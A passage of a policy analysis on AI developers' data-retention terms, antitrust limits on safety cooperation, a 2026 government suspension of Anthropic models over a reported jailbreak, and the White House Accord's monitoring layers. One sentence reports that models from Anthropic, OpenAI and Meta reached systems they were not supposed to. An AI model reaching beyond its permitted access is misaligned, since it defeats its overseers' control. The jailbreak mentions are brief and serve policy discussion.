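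**A joint pledge to refuse ZDR** carries the most legal risk of the three, because ZDR is a term of sale that some customers value. In *Catalano v. Target Sales* (1980), beer wholesalers had agreed to stop giving shops interest-free credit, and the Supreme Court treated the agreement as price fixing. In 1986 the court ruled against dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers, although they said they were protecting patients. In 1978 it rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. Developers who argued that competition over ZDR leads to misuse would be making much the same argument.

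EU law is somewhat more open to such a defence. Article 101(3) can excuse an agreement that brings benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Customer-held monitoring makes the third condition hard to meet, since it suggests that developers can look for misuse without all refusing ZDR. For a breach, the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and in the US, customers who sue successfully can recover three times their losses.

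A safer agreement would set how well a developer must be able to detect abuse and let each company decide how to do it. One might store the data itself and another might use customer-held monitoring, so they would still compete for the banks' business.

### A lawsuit over slowing down

A similar dispute, about the pace of development rather than access terms, has already reached a US court. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies six days later. They say an agreed slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less.

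Amodei anticipated this problem in the essay and asked the US government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from public statements like these.

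That is a weakness, because several executives can welcome the same essay without promising one another anything. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if they found private commitments. The companies were certainly in contact. OpenAI's head of global affairs said in mid-September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). But companies can work together on safety without agreeing on pace.

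A joint pledge to refuse ZDR would be easier to challenge than a joint pledge to slow development. A bank that lost ZDR could point to the clause in its old contract, while customers of a developer that slowed down would have to show that they would otherwise have a better model by now.

The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). US law generally protects rivals who lobby together, even for a rule that would reduce competition. Developers can therefore ask for a law that forbids ZDR, even if it would be illegal for them to agree among themselves to refuse it.

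### Guidance or an exemption

Uncertainty about competition law may deter cooperation that would be legal. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny can discourage laboratories from joint testing and information sharing even when these are clearly beneficial. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that policymakers already have the tools to fix this.

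In February 2026, the FTC and the Department of Justice asked for comments on new guidance for business collaborations. In its reply, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for safe harbours (defined kinds of cooperation that the agencies promise not to challenge) for AI safety and cybersecurity.

AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The headline suggests that the administration saw this as an attempt to keep competitors out. Critics of the industry agreed, and Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

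Most antitrust specialists seem to oppose an exemption for rivals that coordinate the rollout of new capabilities, but would welcome guidance. Most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's expert panel took this view in anonymous answers that its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published in November. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that agencies could legally weigh safety against lost competition, because of the engineers' case.

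Several suggested business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. This would suit a joint standard for detecting abuse, because the companies could submit the text before adopting it. A letter wouldn't help much with a pledge to refuse ZDR, because the department would probably oppose the pledge.

### What developers share through the Frontier Model Forum

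Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in 2023. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to exchange information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* describes. It covers:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (ways to get around a model's safeguards) and attempts to corrupt training data
- threats, such as likely attackers, their methods and the technical signs of an attack
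- worrying capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or hacking

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, under arrangements that protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. None of this concerns the terms that members offer customers. The report is the Forum's own assessment, and the Forum doesn't say how often or how quickly members share.

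In April, the members extended their cooperation to distillation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. FDD (2026), a national security think tank, welcomed this but argued that wider sharing would need more explicit government oversight. Sharing the signs of a copying campaign helps each company protect itself, but an agreement on which customers to refuse could amount to an anticompetitive boycott.

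Sharing information about attackers can also weaken the case for strict terms. If a strict developer finds attackers in its stored data and warns a loose rival, the rival gets some of the benefit of storage without storing anything. If the warnings cut the extra misuse cost of undercutting, d, from 6 to 1, undercutting becomes worthwhile once the sensitive share passes 14%, instead of 24%. The warnings still prevent harm, so this is no reason to stop them. Members could reduce the problem by sharing more with those who contribute more.

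The Forum could be more useful for measuring misuse that moves from one developer to another, which requires records from several developers. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) says that information sharing, incident reporting and incident response serve different purposes, and that confusing them can produce schemes too broad to act on or too narrow for oversight. Counting the abusers who move would need a fourth arrangement, in which every member uses common definitions and regularly reports figures.

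### The suspension of June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used its national security export controls. Anthropic disabled both models for everybody, presumably because it couldn't tell within hours which users were American.

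The letter gave no details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. According to Anthropic, the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic was defending its product, and the government's evidence isn't public.

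Anthropic also cited its storage rule in its defence. It wrote that no safeguard stops every jailbreak, so it kept 30 days of data to detect and study successful ones, at a "real cost" with customers. So Anthropic had accepted this drawback partly to make a powerful model safe enough to sell, and the government withdrew the model anyway. According to Lutkus (2026), in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, access returned on July 1 with the storage rule unchanged.

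The suspension applied to only one company, so it did not set a minimum strictness for all developers. Customers could turn to rivals whose models Anthropic considered just as capable of the behaviour in question. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the suspension an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. A developer that already checked nationality might have kept its American customers, so every developer has a new reason to verify identity.

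### Approval, review and the Accord

By July, the government was also influencing who received restricted models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relays a CNBC report that partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, now needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources said it was not. If they are right, this is the closest thing to a common minimum standard for access, because neither company can win customers by approving applicants whom the government would refuse. OpenAI had competed on that point in April, when it argued against deciding centrally who could use such tools. But the arrangement covers only a few restricted models and does not address data retention.

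Models are reviewed before release under a separate process. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to give the Commerce Department's AI testing centre early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security, which EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarises. The order led to a voluntary federal framework for these reviews, which officials finished by August 1 but did not publish.

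On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
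3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of the Accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Each company must set up its internal team and hire its outside auditor by December 31. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that control standards and board reviews follow in January. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until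 Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a date.

The Accord's four requirements concern process, so a developer can meet them all while offering ZDR to every customer or to none. The January standards could change that if they specify how well a company must detect misuse, because an auditor might then ask how the company does so without records. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to discuss standards. Officials' approval wouldn't necessarily protect those talks from an antitrust suit, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that tacit government approval doesn't make a cartel legal.

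The November 9 Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is weaker still. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed it. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

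| Measure | Companies covered | Binding? | What it sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| June suspension | Anthropic | Yes | Who could use two models, with no rule for rivals |
| Approval of partner lists | Anthropic and OpenAI | Disputed | A possible common floor on who gets restricted models |
| Federal review framework | Developers that take part | No | Process, as far as outsiders can tell |
| White House Accord | Six | No | Process |
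| Paris Call | Ten | No | Process |

### How a floor changes the game

A common floor on data terms would forbid plain ZDR on the most capable models. In the two-developer game with σ = 0.3, removing the loose option raises each developer's payoff from 40 to 46, so both might welcome the rule.

The rule needs a penalty to work. If a regulator has a chance q of catching a violation and imposes a fine F, undercutting a strict rival pays only if

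50σm > Δ + d + qF.

The left side is 15 and Δ + d is 12, so undercutting is no longer worthwhile once the expected fine, qF, exceeds 3. The expected fine must exceed 7 for a developer to stay strict even when its rival breaks the rule. With a 25% chance of detection, the fines themselves would have to exceed 12 and 28, respectively. The Accord sets F at zero, so embarrassment is the main deterrent.

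Suppliers that the rule doesn't cover limit what it can achieve. Suppose a share y of the sensitive customers leaves both developers for a foreign service or an open-weight model. Each developer then earns 46 − 15y, which is more than the 40 it would earn without the rule only if y is below 40%. Abusers can leave too, so the rule may reduce misuse of the covered models by more than it reduces misuse overall.

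A government can regulate some of these suppliers. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, even if they publish the weights. This requirement, again, is mostly about process. A government could also require companies that host open models to monitor for abuse, but it could do little about someone who has already downloaded a model and runs it at home.

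The wording of a minimum standard matters as much as its strictness. A law requiring developers to hold customers' data for 30 days would ban Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, leaving banks in the same position as in June. A law requiring developers to be able to detect misuse across 30 days of requests could allow both systems, if tests showed they worked.

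### Privacy law pulls the other way

Safety officials may want developers to keep records, but privacy law makes keeping them burdensome. Lutkus, a lawyer writing for the security company JetStream, warned professionals in June that storage affected their duties under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and the rules protecting clients' communications and financial data. Under their professional rules, American lawyers should also understand the risks of the technology they use. JetStream has a commercial interest in such warnings, but the banks Anthropic consulted raised similar concerns.

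GitHub (2026) dealt with this by leaving Fable 5 off by default for business customers of Copilot, its coding assistant. Only an administrator could turn it on, and doing so counted as acknowledging the storage requirement. This leaves the decision to the customer, and a cautious administrator can keep the model off by doing nothing.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. Preventing abuse can be a valid purpose, but a company would still have to justify keeping the data for 30 days. A developer couldn't rely on an American law that required storage, because the GDPR accepts a legal obligation as grounds for processing only if it comes from EU law or a member state's law. The developer would need other grounds for storing its European customers' data.

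In the game, privacy law raises c, the cost of storage to a sensitive customer. In the earlier example, a strict leader with a large capability lead lost 6 of its 15 sensitive customers and still earned more than it would have with loose terms. If legal work adds $20,000 a year to every sensitive customer's cost, 9 leave and the leader earns 39, less than the 40 it would earn with loose terms. So a privacy rule written without AI misuse in mind can be enough to make a developer abandon strict terms.

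### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

Rules often cost small companies more, relative to their size, than large ones. Suppose a floor bans plain ZDR but allows customer-held monitoring, which costs 1 to build. A developer with 50 customers would choose the monitoring anyway, so the rule costs it nothing. A developer with 5 customers and a tenth as much misuse would pay 1 under ZDR and 1.5 with monitoring. The rule costs this smaller developer 0.5, or a tenth of its margin, and some of its customers may go to the larger one.

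Secrecy makes this worse. In September, more than 25 organisations, including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked Trump to publish the federal review framework. They warned that a framework "shared only with the largest AI companies" could distort the market, help those companies capture their regulator and entrench their models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, cites Semafor's report that officials had previewed the framework to selected companies in August and generally left out smaller and open-source ones. A large developer could therefore prepare its tests and paperwork in advance, while a small one would have to guess. Because leads are short, a small developer could lose much of a new model's value from even a month's delay.

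The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, which usually opposes regulation, to the Center for American Progress, which usually supports it, so the complaint isn't just an excuse to avoid rules. They described harm that secrecy might cause but named no developer it had harmed. They argued for publishing the framework rather than abandoning reviews, accepted that some parts of it might have to stay confidential, and expected Congress to write rules of its own.

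The suspicion of "moat-digging" applies more to an antitrust exemption than to a public law. The leading developers would write the terms of an exemption themselves, in meetings that smaller rivals might not attend, whereas those rivals could at least see a draft law and object to it. The June suspension shows the risk of the other extreme, in which officials act alone on evidence that nobody else can examine. Anthropic responded that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

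The case for rules rests on what developers did without them. Anthropic tightened its data terms alone, and within twelve weeks it was exempting eligible customers. The six companies signed the Accord after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed that their models had reached systems they weren't supposed to. Anthropic and OpenAI already had written safety frameworks by then. One of the Chamber's experts concluded that the major developers had proved they lacked the incentive to protect the public, and wanted regulation in advance.

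That is too strong as a general claim, because developers vetted users of hacking tools and built customer-held monitoring without any law requiring it, though both measures were also good for business. Voluntary restraint is least likely to last when a restriction drives away valuable customers and most of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people. A rule could be limited to such cases, and to models above a certain level of ability instead of companies above a certain size. Small developers would then have to comply only if their models were very capable, and they would have to meet the same minimum standard as large ones.
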